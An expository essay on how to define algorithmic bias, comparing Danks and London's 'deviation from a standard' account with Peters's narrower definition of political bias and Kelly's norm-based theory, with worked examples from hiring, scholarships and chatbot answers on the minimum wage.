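# Algorithmic bias as departure from a standard, and what it means for political bias in AI

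## What is in dispute when an AI system is called biased?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. It is biased when its output, or the way it processes information, departs from some standard. The phrase "algorithmic bias" became familiar mainly through software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, or which defendants count as likely to reoffend. Chatbots have since drawn a different complaint, that their writing leans to one political side.

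The wide definition of bias, as departure from a standard, comes from the philosophers Danks and London (2017) in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. The standard can be a true value, a law, a moral rule or a social expectation, so the claim "this system is biased" is incomplete until it names one. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe an unstated "relative to" behind the word. People who don't name the standard can argue at length about whether a system is biased, even if they would all describe its behaviour in the same way.

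### How the systems learn

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI instead learns patterns from examples that developers train it on, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains.

*Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Peters, 2022) uses hiring software as a toy example. A training program learns from old CVs that recruiters have labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable". In the simplest version, the program turns each CV into a list of features (years of experience, type of degree, certain words on the page) and gives each feature a number, called a weight. It adds up the weighted features to get a prediction, compares the prediction with the recruiter's label, and adjusts the weights when the two differ. It goes through the CVs many times, until the predictions stop getting closer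 to the labels. The finished model can then score CVs from new applicants.

Nobody in this process writes down what makes a good employee. The model reproduces whatever patterns connect the CVs to the recruiters' verdicts, including, perhaps, some that no recruiter would openly defend. Removing a sensitive feature from the data may not prevent this, because a harmless-looking feature, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information. Researchers call such a feature a proxy.

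A chatbot is built on a large language model, which developers train in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but converses poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the second stage, gave only Bush's name and dates in office.

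That second stage is post-training. Developers first show the model many examples of questions with good answers. Then people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such comparisons help to deal with the inconsistency of the scores people give. A separate reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. Lambert stresses that preference training is now only one part of post-training, alongside practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

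A political question such as whether a government should raise the minimum wage has no agreed correct answer. A chatbot's reply therefore depends largely on the text the model learned from, the kinds of reply its developers and their raters favoured, and any instructions and filters the company added to the finished model. People chose each of these, though perhaps without politics in mind.

### Three meanings of one word

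The word "bias" was originally neutral. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces it to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, in which a ball heavier on one side curves as it rolls. Several fields have since adopted the word, and three of its meanings cause most of the difficulty in arguments about AI.

For a statistician, bias is the gap between the expected value of an estimate and the true value:

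Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E[θ̂] is the average the estimate would have if one repeated the same procedure many times. Suppose 40% of voters support a party, and a pollster who telephones only at midday would find 44% on average. The bias is +4 points. One poll that happens to come out at 37% through bad luck does not show bias, since the formula concerns the procedure and not the single result. Nor does anyone have to be at fault. The pollster may be entirely honest and simply reach too many retired people. (Even this definition slips in use. Hoiem, in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a set of university lecture slides, describes statistical bias as a failure to reach the true value even with infinite samples. Statisticians have another name for that, inconsistency, and an estimate can be off on average in small samples while still closing in on the truth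 as the samples grow.)

Engineers who build learning systems use "bias" in yet another sense, and they don't mean it as a criticism. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) defines inductive biases as the assumptions an algorithm uses to build a general model from limited training data. One such assumption might be that CVs with similar features deserve similar scores. Every learning system has some assumptions like this, because past examples alone never determine how to treat a new case.

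Bias in this sense can increase while statistical bias decreases. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on how learning assumptions evolve, shows this for a simple model in an appendix. In that model, statistical bias is lowest when the assumption is as strong as possible and correct, and highest when it is equally strong but wrong. An engineer who strengthens a correct assumption can therefore make a program more biased in this sense while reducing its statistical bias.

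Most people take "bias" to mean prejudice or unfairness. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought this meaning into computer science in 1996 with a definition, quoted by Ghosh and Wilson, of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Nothing in the formula above or the engineer's list of assumptions corresponds to the word "unfairly". Prejudice in the strict sense is an attitude, but a hiring model can be called biased in this sense even if it has no attitudes. The charge can concern how the model treats people, or the attitudes of those who labelled its examples.

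People who use different meanings of "biased" can quickly misunderstand each other. Suppose a firm's recruiters judged suitable 50 of every 100 qualified applicants who had not campaigned for a political party, but only 30 of every 100 equally qualified applicants who had. A model trained on those verdicts gives campaigners a 30% chance of being judged suitable and everyone else 50%. The firm's statistician reports no bias because the predictions match the verdicts on average. A rejected campaigner says the scores are biased because two people with the same qualifications received different ones. An engineer says the model must be biased, or it could not have learned anything. These claims don't contradict each other, because each uses "biased" in a different sense.

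The statistician's answer also depends on which quantity is treated as the true value. If the firm cares about who would do the job well, and half of the applicants in each group would, then the campaigners' 30% is 20 points too low. By the same formula, the model now has a large statistical bias.

Specialists can be as imprecise as the public about what they mean by "bias". Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years in four leading venues, and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of the word. Their standard is a little harsh, since it doesn't count a purely mathematical measure as a working definition, but a reader given only a measure doesn't know what it is measuring. Adding a qualifier does not always make the meaning clear. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "model bias" can mean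 bias that shows up in a model or bias that starts there, and anyone who hopes to fix the problem needs to know which.

### Describing and judging

Two people can agree on the meaning of "bias" and still misunderstand each other, because one is describing and the other is judging. "This model scores campaigners 20 points lower" is a descriptive claim about how things are, while "it should not" is a normative claim about how they ought to be. Danks and London complain that speakers use "bias" sometimes as a descriptive term and sometimes as a pejorative one, and the shift is easy to miss. For example, a researcher may measure a lean and call it bias, and readers who see the word repeated in a headline may conclude that somebody has done something wrong.

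A related distinction is between standards and norms. A standard is anything one can compare a system's output with, and a norm is a standard that the output ought to meet. Last year's hiring rate and the share of voters who want a higher minimum wage are both standards, but it does not follow that this year's hiring should match last year's or that a chatbot should reflect the voters' views. Measurement can show how far a system departs from a standard, but showing that the standard is also a norm takes an argument, however precise the measurement is.

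Political slant is a measurable lean of content towards one political side. The term does not imply that the lean is wrong. Political bias is departure from a stated standard for treating political people, groups or views. Peters uses "algorithmic political bias" more narrowly, for cases where a system's output unfairly favours or disadvantages someone or something because of political orientation. A slanted reply is not necessarily biased in this narrow sense, and an employer's software can be biased against campaigners even if it produces no political content.

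### Left and right

Most work on political slant places people and opinions on a line from left to right. The line is not arbitrary. According to Peters's summary, studies from around the world repeatedly associate the left with equality, progress, personal freedom, internationalism and state intervention in the economy, and the right with traditional values, authority, order, nationalism and freer markets.

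Still, the left-right line is a rough measure. The content of each side differs between countries, the two sides overlap on some positions, and each ranges from mild to extreme. "Liberal" means left-wing in American usage, but in much of Europe it often suggests a belief in free markets. The line also combines economic questions with cultural ones. A voter who wants a higher minimum wage and stricter border controls is on the left on the first issue and on the right on the second. Averaging the two would make that voter a centrist, which misdescribes both positions. "Left-leaning" therefore conveys little unless the country, and often the issue, is specified.

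### Two cases

Consider a company that receives two CVs with the same degree, the same experience and the same references. One also mentions two years of campaigning for a socialist cause. The company's hiring system, which learned from recruiters' past decisions, gives that CV a lower score, although no programmer told it to look at politics. (The cause could as easily be a conservative one. Peters argues that people on the left and right have equal reason to worry.)

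Whether the score is biased depends on the standard it is compared with. It may be exactly right by the standard of the recruiters' own record, but too low compared with the score that the same CV would get without the line about campaigning. A defender of the system might reply that campaigning can be relevant to a job. It surely is for a post as a party organiser, but its relevance to a post in accounting is harder to justify. So the case raises a question about which features of a person ought to count, and for what.

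In the other case, a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot might argue for an increase, argue against one, set out both sides, or decline to take a view. Part of the question is descriptive and concerns what happened to pay and employment in places that raised the minimum. Research can supply a standard for that part, even if economists disagree about the findings. The rest is normative. It requires weighing a pay rise for many low-paid workers against the possible loss of work for a few, and no measurement can determine how much weight each should get.

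Whether an AI system's reply is biased depends on what it is compared with. One might compare it with the balance of public opinion, the views of economists, or an ideal of equal space for each side. A reply that meets one of these standards can easily fail another.

Murray-Rust and colleagues think that decision systems and general conversation with a chatbot differ in principle. A decision system can take its standard from outside, such as from a law or a list of protected characteristics. Conversation, in their view, has no such standard, because there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare with the actual one. This probably makes hiring sound simpler than it is, since someone must still decide whether politics belongs on the list. But bias is harder to test for in conversation. A tester can delete the campaigning line from the CV and compare the new score with the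 first. The minimum-wage question has no equally obvious counterpart. A tester can ask the chatbot to argue for a rise, then against one, and compare the replies for length and quality, but only after choosing even-handedness as the standard.

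## What does it mean to define bias as deviation from a standard?

Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, a computer system is biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A lending program that rejects one good applicant because of a random fault does not discriminate systematically, since the fault follows no pattern. A program that always rejects people who have never repaid a loan is systematic, but few would call it unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum consider discrimination unfair if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate" (quoted in Stinson 2022, *Fuck the Algorithm*).

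They sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or the system's designers. Technical bias comes from the design itself. Emergent bias arises in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. Real cases don't always fit one category. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the app was likely to favour those streets. One can attribute this to inequality in society, the app's dependence on certain phones, or a mistaken idea of who would use it.

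Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition requires deciding that the grounds for a system's decisions are unreasonable before calling it biased. Danks and London first ask what standard the system departs from, and then whether the departure matters.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* defines bias as deviation from a standard, following what Danks and London call an older and more neutral use of the word. This definition does not imply that bias is bad. The paper starts with the popular worry that an algorithm is "not merely a neutral transformer of data or extractor of information", but Danks and London do not use that worry as their definition.

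One of Danks and London's examples concerns occupations rather than computers. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions depart from the balance of the sexes in the population, so both are statistically biased by that standard. Whether either is morally biased depends on the right moral baseline and on how the imbalance came about. Given the history of American workplaces, Danks and London think such a gap is more likely to reflect discrimination when it disadvantages women, but they don't rule out that men face unfair obstacles in speech pathology.

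### Five sources of bias

Danks and London describe five ways in which an algorithm can come to depart from a standard.

The most familiar source of algorithmic bias is training data. Suppose a self-driving car intended for the whole United States learns only from driving in Pittsburgh. It will pick up local customs along with the general rules of the road. The same car may have no statistical bias compared with how people drive in Pittsburgh, but a good deal compared with how people drive across the country. The national standard is the relevant one because the car's makers intend it to be used nationwide.

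Developers may also bias training data on purpose. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps to allocate healthcare. Its predictions will affect who gets treated, and therefore how healthy different people are in future, so an algorithm trained on data from an unjust system may help to preserve the injustice. Suppose a poor district has 40% of the patients who need a treatment but received only 20% of the places last year. The developers could train the algorithm on data in which the district receives 40%. This would introduce a bias relative to a statistical standard, the actual record, to remove a bias relative to a moral standard.

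A second source of bias is focus, meaning which information the algorithm uses or ignores. An algorithm that uses a feature the law forbids is biased relative to a legal standard, even if its data are sound and its predictions are accurate.

Bias can also come from processing, the algorithm's own mathematics. Statisticians often prefer a biased estimator because its results vary less from one sample to the next. The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

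Average squared error = bias² + variance

An estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an average squared error of 5, while an unbiased estimator with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9, so anyone who wants small errors should choose the biased one. Danks and London think that many, perhaps most, cases of processing bias are deliberate choices of this sort. Another of their examples is an autonomous weapon with an added module that stops it from firing at targets near a UNESCO-protected site. The module is installed to make the weapon's decisions depart from what they would otherwise have been.

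Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the setting it was meant for. The American self-driving car would be dangerous in Britain, where people drive on the left. Less obviously, software moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic may depend on resources that the clinic lacks. Danks and London concede that one could blame the user here rather than the algorithm. The difference between this source of bias and training data is small and depends on what the makers intended. If they meant the car for the whole world, the bias comes from their American data, but if they meant it only for America, the bias comes from using it in Britain.

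The last source of bias is interpretation. Suppose a monitoring system gives each person a score for "surveillance value". The score might measure uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that they are doing something worth watching, or their resemblance to past wrongdoers. An operator who mistakes one of these for another will watch the wrong people, even if every score is correct.

Because bias can enter at several points, developers can sometimes use one bias to cancel another. If they know their measurements are skewed but cannot fix them, they can build an opposite skew into the processing. The system as a whole may then be statistically unbiased even though two of its parts are biased.

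*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a later survey co-written by one of the same philosophers, follows the stages of an algorithm's development instead. It adds the choice of what to predict, a source of bias that has no clear place among the five. Developers must make this choice before collecting any data. A university that wants to predict "student success" has to turn success into something it can measure, such as grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades may rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades, even if both sets of grades are accurate.

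### When every option is biased

Danks and London argue that developers may have to choose between biases when a feature helps to predict an outcome but morally or legally should not be used. An algorithm that uses the feature violates the moral or legal standard, and one that ignores it departs from the statistical standard because it discards predictive information. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning in these cases, since the word suggests a goal that no system can reach.

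In an example from Peters, a university awards scholarships with the help of a model trained on former students' records. The records are correct and representative, but liberal students have achieved less at this university, perhaps because of structural disadvantages. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 liberal and 1,000 conservative students arrived with identical grades, and 400 of the liberals and 600 of the conservatives became high achievers. A model that takes political views into account will estimate a 40% chance of high achievement for a new liberal applicant with those grades and a 60% chance for a conservative one.

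One statistical standard for these scores is the actual rate of high achievement in each group. By that standard, the bias is 40 − 40 = 0 points for liberals and 60 − 60 = 0 points for conservatives. A moral standard could instead require that applicants with the same grades receive the same score. By that standard, the scores should be equal, but they are 20 points apart.

Suppose the university removes political orientation from the data, along with every proxy for it. The remaining data show only that 1,000 of 2,000 students with these grades did well, so the model gives each of them a 50% chance of doing well.

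| Model | Score for liberals | Score for conservatives | Statistical bias within each group | Gap between equally qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses politics | 40% | 60% | 0 and 0 points | 20 points |
| Ignores politics | 50% | 50% | +10 and −10 points | 0 points |

The second model has no moral bias, but its scores are 10 points too high for liberals and 10 points too low for conservatives. Whether it has a statistical bias depends on which statistical standard is used. The average score across all 2,000 students is 50%, which equals the overall rate of high achievement, so the model has no statistical bias if the standard is the rate for the whole intake. It has one only if the standard is the rate within each political group.

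Danks and London raise a harder case but do not resolve it. Suppose gender correlates with a trait that matters for a job and that an employer may properly consider, but that is difficult to measure. May the employer use gender as a proxy for the trait? The algorithm would still be using gender, but only to estimate something unobjectionable.

Accuracy and fairness also conflict in tests of language models. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, took sentences from Indian news reports, blanked out the names of religions and castes, and asked models to fill the gaps. They wanted models to respect the articles of the Indian Constitution on equality and non-discrimination. They measured bias by the share of blanks that a model filled correctly, so a more accurate model scored as more biased. If a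 report on job quotas had named Dalits, the castes that others long treated as untouchable, the answer "Dalit" scored 100% for bias and "Muslim" scored zero.

The measure is based on the idea that a model which can recover a group's name from the context associates the group with the topic. That is sensible, but it overlooks prejudice in wrong answers. A model that put "Muslim" into every story about a security threat would score zero on each story that was about somebody else, and those are surely the worst cases.

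### System, output and standard

Danks and London's definition is easiest to see as a relation with three places. Algorithm A is biased in its output O, relative to standard S, when O departs from S. Where both output and standard are numbers, one can write:

Bias of A relative to S = O − S

If the standard S is the true value θ and the output O is the average estimate E[θ̂], the deviation is the statistician's formula for bias, E[θ̂] − θ. If S is a law or a moral rule, the deviation usually can't be calculated by subtraction, and people have to judge whether the output breaks the rule and how seriously.

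Danks and London call the claim that an algorithm is biased "uninformative" on its own, because it leaves out what kind of norm the algorithm deviates from, how large the deviation is, where it comes from and whether it is objectionable all things considered. Companies have more reason to claim that an algorithm is unbiased, and that claim is also uninformative on its own.

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, shows what happens when both sides omit the standard. Fazelpour and Danks observe that its defenders usually mean that it is statistically unbiased, while its opponents are concerned with moral bias. Both can be right if the data reflect something morally wrong in the world. (The dispute also involves conflicts between statistical measures of fairness, so moral and statistical standards are not the whole of it.)

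Fazelpour and Danks revise the definition of algorithmic bias to "systematic deviation in algorithm output, performance, or impact" relative to some norm or standard. The word "systematic" restores one of Friedman and Nissenbaum's two conditions but not the other, so an isolated deviation no longer counts as bias, but a harmless pattern of deviations still does.

Adding "impact" matters because an algorithm's effects depend on how people use it. Suppose a university's model systematically predicts low grades for minority students. If the university uses the predictions to refuse admission, it harms those students. If it uses the same predictions to decide who gets extra tuition, they may benefit. Fazelpour and Danks also point out that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. So the relation needs a fourth place for the setting in which people use the algorithm,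 which an auditor cannot determine from the code alone.

### Peters's narrower definition

Peters cites Danks and London for a definition of algorithmic bias that differs considerably from theirs. In the introduction, Peters calls an algorithm biased if it tends "to not merely neutrally transform or extract information from data" and its handling of the data departs from a normative standard, so that one group ends up "unfairly privileged over another based on aspects of their social identity".

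The opening words of Peters's definition come from the popular worry that Danks and London reported to introduce their subject, but Peters makes non-neutrality part of what bias is. Danks and London count any deviation from a standard as bias. The closing words of Peters's definition add that the deviation must give somebody an unfair advantage over somebody else on the basis of social identity.

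Peters's definition brings back Friedman and Nissenbaum's condition of unfairness in a stricter form. They required only that the grounds for a decision be unreasonable or inappropriate, whether or not those grounds related to identity. A program that refused loans to people whose application numbers ended in 7 would meet their definition but not Peters's.

For political bias, Peters adjusts the wording again. The standard is now "moral or social", with no mention of statistics, and the definition covers unfair treatment of content as well as of people or groups. This matters for chatbots because a system can treat an argument for lower taxes unfairly for being conservative, even though the argument has no social identity.

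Definitions of this narrower type are common, and *Bias by Design?* (2025), a study of AI in healthcare, lists several. One counts an algorithm as biased if it benefits or disadvantages some people more than others "without a justified reason". Another, specific to health, counts an algorithm as biased only if it compounds existing inequities, which would exclude an algorithm that created a new one.

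### Is "deviation from a standard" too wide?

Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that Danks and London's definition covers things nobody calls bias. Every crime departs from the standard of legal behaviour, so every crime would be a bias. An athlete who fell short at a team trial would have given a biased performance, even if only 2% of those who tried out made the team.

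The burglar example has a counterpart in software, so Danks and London couldn't answer it by saying that they were defining bias only in algorithms. A payroll program that crashes every Friday departs from the standard of working properly, but its owner would call it broken rather than biased. Requiring the departure to be "systematic" doesn't help, because the program crashes every Friday.

Waters and Honenberger prefer to define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", an idea they adapt from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. This definition fits unequal treatment well. Two applicants who differ only in their politics should get the same score, and the symmetry is broken if they don't. But Waters and Honenberger also count a mismatch between a model and what it represents, or between a system's processes and ideal ones, as a broken symmetry. By that reasoning, the payroll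 program breaks the symmetry between how it runs and how it ideally would, and the burglar breaks the symmetry between conduct and law. The definition therefore still counts these unwanted cases as bias unless the words "contextually relevant" exclude them, and Danks and London could add those words to their own definition.

Danks and London need some restriction on which standards count, because anyone can invent one. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) observes that people would not normally call an implicit preference for an apple over a pear a bias, since no ideal requires them to want both equally. If bias is simply deviation from a standard, the preference is biased relative to a standard of equal liking and unbiased relative to a standard of preferring apples, though neither claim is worth making. Danks and London would probably respond that the intended use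 determines which standard is relevant, as they do in the Pittsburgh car example.

The definition of bias as deviation from a standard is probably broader than what people ordinarily mean by "bias". This is a minor fault, because the definition is meant to make people state their standard. "The payroll program is biased relative to the standard of running on Fridays" is odd English, but it misleads nobody. The breadth causes harm only when a speaker doesn't state the standard.

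A broad definition also suits the way specialists talk. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analysed the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they tend to share. Of the 18 topics they found, only three concerned social and ethical bias. The others concerned algorithms, data and particular applications, and some researchers treated bias as a parameter to adjust rather than a fault. Because the search selected articles by the word "bias", it was bound to collect every sense of the word and cannot show which is correct. But a definition that requires unfairness would exclude much of what the field calls bias.

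### Does Peters's definition leave out real cases?

Peters's definition excludes a leading example from the paper that Peters cites, a self-driving car that has learned only Pittsburgh's customs and misjudges traffic in Phoenix. The car does not privilege one social group over another. One could say that it favours the people of Pittsburgh, but hardly because of who they are.

A more serious omission is harm that falls on everyone. Fazelpour and Danks distinguish comparative harms, in which an algorithm unjustly favours one group, from non-comparative harms, in which it makes everybody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both kinds of complaint but leaves open whether the non-comparative kind is about fairness. Imagine a program that overstates every defendant's risk of reoffending by 15 points. Many people who should have gone home might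 stay in prison, yet no group would have gained an advantage over another. The program would be statistically biased but, by Peters's definition, not algorithmically biased.

Peters could answer that this is a different kind of grave injustice and needs another name. That usage is reasonable, but it means that mentioning statistical standards in the general definition adds almost nothing, because a statistical deviation counts as bias only when it also produces an unfair privilege.

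Other cases depend on what "based on" means. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area put pupils into online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. According to Stinson, pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identify as white.

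By Friedman and Nissenbaum's test the delay was unfair, since a surname is an unreasonable ground for withholding two weeks of school. Peters's definition gives no clear result. The surname acted as a proxy for ethnicity, which suggests the case should count as bias, but ethnicity played no part in the choice of the rule, and a white pupil called Zimmerman would have waited just as long. Stinson also recalls an exam hall in which all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. Alphabetical order had grouped these students by ethnicity but deprived them of nothing, since they had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else.

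Position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of its place in a list, raises a similar difficulty for politics. Ghosh and Wilson excluded papers on it from their review because it does not concern human identity, but they kept papers on slanted content, such as political bias, that can lead to harm. Suppose a user pastes two party manifestos into a chatbot and asks which is better, and the chatbot tends to choose whichever comes first. The first party benefits because of its position, not its politics, and swapping the manifestos would benefit the other party. This is a bias relative to the standard that order should make no difference, but it is not political bias as Peters defines it. A tester who always put the left-wing party first could easily mistake it for political bias.

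Peters's definition can still serve its purpose, which is to identify a particular wrong done to people and views because of their politics. But it is a poor general definition, because a system can be badly biased without meeting it.

### In what sense is a statistical standard normative?

Peters lists statistical standards among "normative" ones, and Fazelpour and Danks do much the same. This needs explaining if a norm is a standard that ought to be met, because a population average is a fact about how things are. For example, the ratio of men to women in a country does not by itself mean that the ratio among speech pathologists ought to be the same.

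Deviation from the true value can count as a failure when someone aims to be accurate. Someone who sets out to estimate the percentage of students who will drop out ought to get close to the real figure, and a method that is always ten points too high fails at that task. This "ought" concerns accuracy, not morality, and applies equally to a forecast of the wheat harvest. Even then, a little bias can be worth accepting for a large reduction in variance, because both contribute to mean squared error.

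Moral values affect what people choose to estimate and which errors they consider most important. Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers nearly always optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, so the algorithm embodies a view about what is important. A university that predicts who will drop out will probably help different students from one that predicts who will get low grades. But once a university has chosen to predict who will drop out, whether its predictions match the drop-out rate is a factual question, and people who dislike the choice can still agree on the answer.

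*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language software, takes a stronger view. It calls the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process", since researchers treat some behaviour as good and some as harmful even when they do not give their reasons, and it asks them to state what the harm is and who suffers it. That is good advice for research into harm, the survey's main concern, but not every use of "bias" involves such a judgement. A pollster who finds that midday calls overstate a party's support by four points has measured a bias without judging anyone's conduct.

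Murray-Rust and colleagues instead question whether there is always a standard to name. They discuss policies that require people to use their real names online. They argue that no universal standard determines what a real name is, so enforcing such a policy means taking a position on the question, and calling a system that does so biased or unbiased hides this. The relational definition still applies, because it requires only that the speaker name a standard, not that everyone accept it. One can compare the system's decisions with the names on people's passports, or with the names their friends use. A performer whom everyone knows by a stage name might fail by the first standard and pass by the second, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

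## Does bias require a norm, or can it be defined without one?

Danks and London define bias as departure from a standard, which can be of any kind. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, later argued in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that the standard has to be a genuine norm, one that really applies to whoever or whatever departs from it. Louise Antony, in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), and Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Varieties of Bias* (2024), leave out the standard and define bias by what it does for a person or machine that has to reach a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

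Johnson tests both theories on an imaginary applicant, Mary, whom three graduate programmes in mathematics reject. The evaluator at the first, Mr T, has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. The second, Ms O, sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary just seems less suitable, for reasons she could not defend if questioned. The third is MatGPT, a program trained on records of past students who went on to successful careers in mathematics, most of them men. Nearly everyone would say that Mary faced bias all three times, but the theories differ over what the three evaluators have in common.

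### Kelly's account

Kelly defines bias as a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". The departures have to be systematic, so a referee whose mistakes follow no pattern is bad at the job but not biased. The word "genuine" excludes invented standards and standards that only describe what people usually do. So a preference for apples over pears is not a bias on this account, although Danks and London's definition could count it as one.

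The norms can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). As Johnson applies the account, an evaluator who disregards Mary's exceptional grades breaks the epistemic norm of believing what the evidence supports, and one who won't consider her because he doesn't respect women breaks a moral norm. MatGPT can't respect or disrespect women, but its scores can still depart systematically from what the applicants' records support. Kelly holds that people, samples and algorithms can all be biased in the full sense, and doesn't treat any of them as the basic case.

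Which norm applies can depend on who is acting. An essay on Kelly's book in the online journal Public Discourse (2023) describes a woman who reasons impartially about a rescue at a swimming pool, and so neglects a child to whom she has a special obligation. Most people would find her callous. If she were the pool's lifeguard, whose job is to protect everyone there impartially, the same choice would be tragic but not callous. Being unbiased therefore does not always require treating everybody alike, and on Kelly's account one has to work out what a person in that role ought to do before deciding whether they are biased.

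### Why people find their opponents biased

If bias is departure from a genuine norm, then people who disagree about the norm, or about the facts, will disagree about who is biased. If a chatbot regularly tells users that a higher minimum wage would destroy many jobs, someone who thinks the research shows small losses will see repeated errors in the same direction and call the chatbot biased, while someone who thinks the losses are large will see correct answers. Both are applying Kelly's definition properly, and neither needs to know how the company built the chatbot.

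Kelly goes further and holds that in many disagreements we are rationally required to regard the other side as biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views. The reasoning is fairly ordinary, since anyone who believes something is committed to thinking that people who regularly deny it are regularly wrong.

The same idea explains what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice other people's biases more readily than one's own. In Johnson's summary, people judge both their own conduct and other people's by their own norms, and mostly find that they comply while others depart from them. Looking inward more honestly would not help much. Kelly's talk abstract, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, argues that introspection is necessarily unreliable at detecting bias, not just unreliable in fact.

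None of this makes bias a matter of opinion. Either a higher minimum wage destroys many jobs or it doesn't, and one of the chatbot's two judges has the facts wrong. But an accusation of bias is less informative when the critic already rejects the content of the reply, because it mostly repeats that disagreement. It is more informative when the critic agrees with the reply and still thinks the chatbot reached it in the wrong way.

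Kelly also claims that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to stand firm when others disagree. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the example of Truenorth, who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence of having it. Truenorth is blindfolded and spun round at a party, and points north ten times out of ten without hearing the result of any attempt. The reviewer thinks that Truenorth is reliable but no more rational than a lucky guesser, and that an unbiased person with no evidence of being unbiased is in the same position. Kelly has since defended the claim in *Bias Defended*, a reply to other critics. The disagreement is partly about what "a stronger position" means. People who want a guide across a desert should prefer Truenorth to a guesser. But if two people each claim an inborn sense of direction and point different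 ways, they can't settle who is right by observing that one of them probably is.

### Departures that nobody calls bias

A systematic departure from a genuine norm isn't always a bias. Johnson gives the example of consistently pronouncing the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". Kelly's own examples include someone who makes the same mistake every time in long division. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds people who regularly commit a logical fallacy, such as arguing that if rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, then it must have rained. Requiring the norm to be genuine doesn't exclude these cases, or the burglar who was a problem for Danks and London's definition, since the norm against burglary is also genuine.

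Kelly defends the theory as an explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a cleaner one that captures what is theoretically important, and it may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that errors in logic are not a marginal case, because they are numerous and people criticise them, yet hardly anyone calls them biases.

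A better answer draws on Kelly's observation, elsewhere in the book, that typical cases of bias break a symmetry by failing to treat like cases alike in some relevant respect. MatGPT does this if it scores two applicants differently when their records differ only in gender, but a person who says "girdle" is not treating one thing worse than another similar thing.

The reviewer's hardest example is a basketball referee who makes the same mistake equally often for both teams. When a defender moves sideways into an attacking player's path and they collide, the foul is the defender's, but this referee always calls it against the attacker. According to the reviewer, the referee is incompetent but not biased, although the calls depart systematically from the rules. Symmetry seems to explain this verdict, because the referee treats both teams the same. But the referee also favours defenders over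 attackers, so a team that relies on running at the basket would have good reason to complain of bias. The symmetry test therefore gives different verdicts depending on whether one compares teams or positions, and somebody has to decide which comparison is relevant.

Kelly doesn't believe that people must always treat like cases alike. The usual illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands at equal distances from two identical bales of hay. If it treated them exactly alike it would never choose, and would starve. The donkey therefore has good reason to treat one bale differently, although the bales give it no reason to prefer either. If it always went left, it would break the presumed symmetry norm in a systematic way, and Johnson suggests that whether we call it biased depends on how much sympathy we have for a neutral use of the word. (A donkey that could toss a coin would avoid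 starvation without favouring left over right.)

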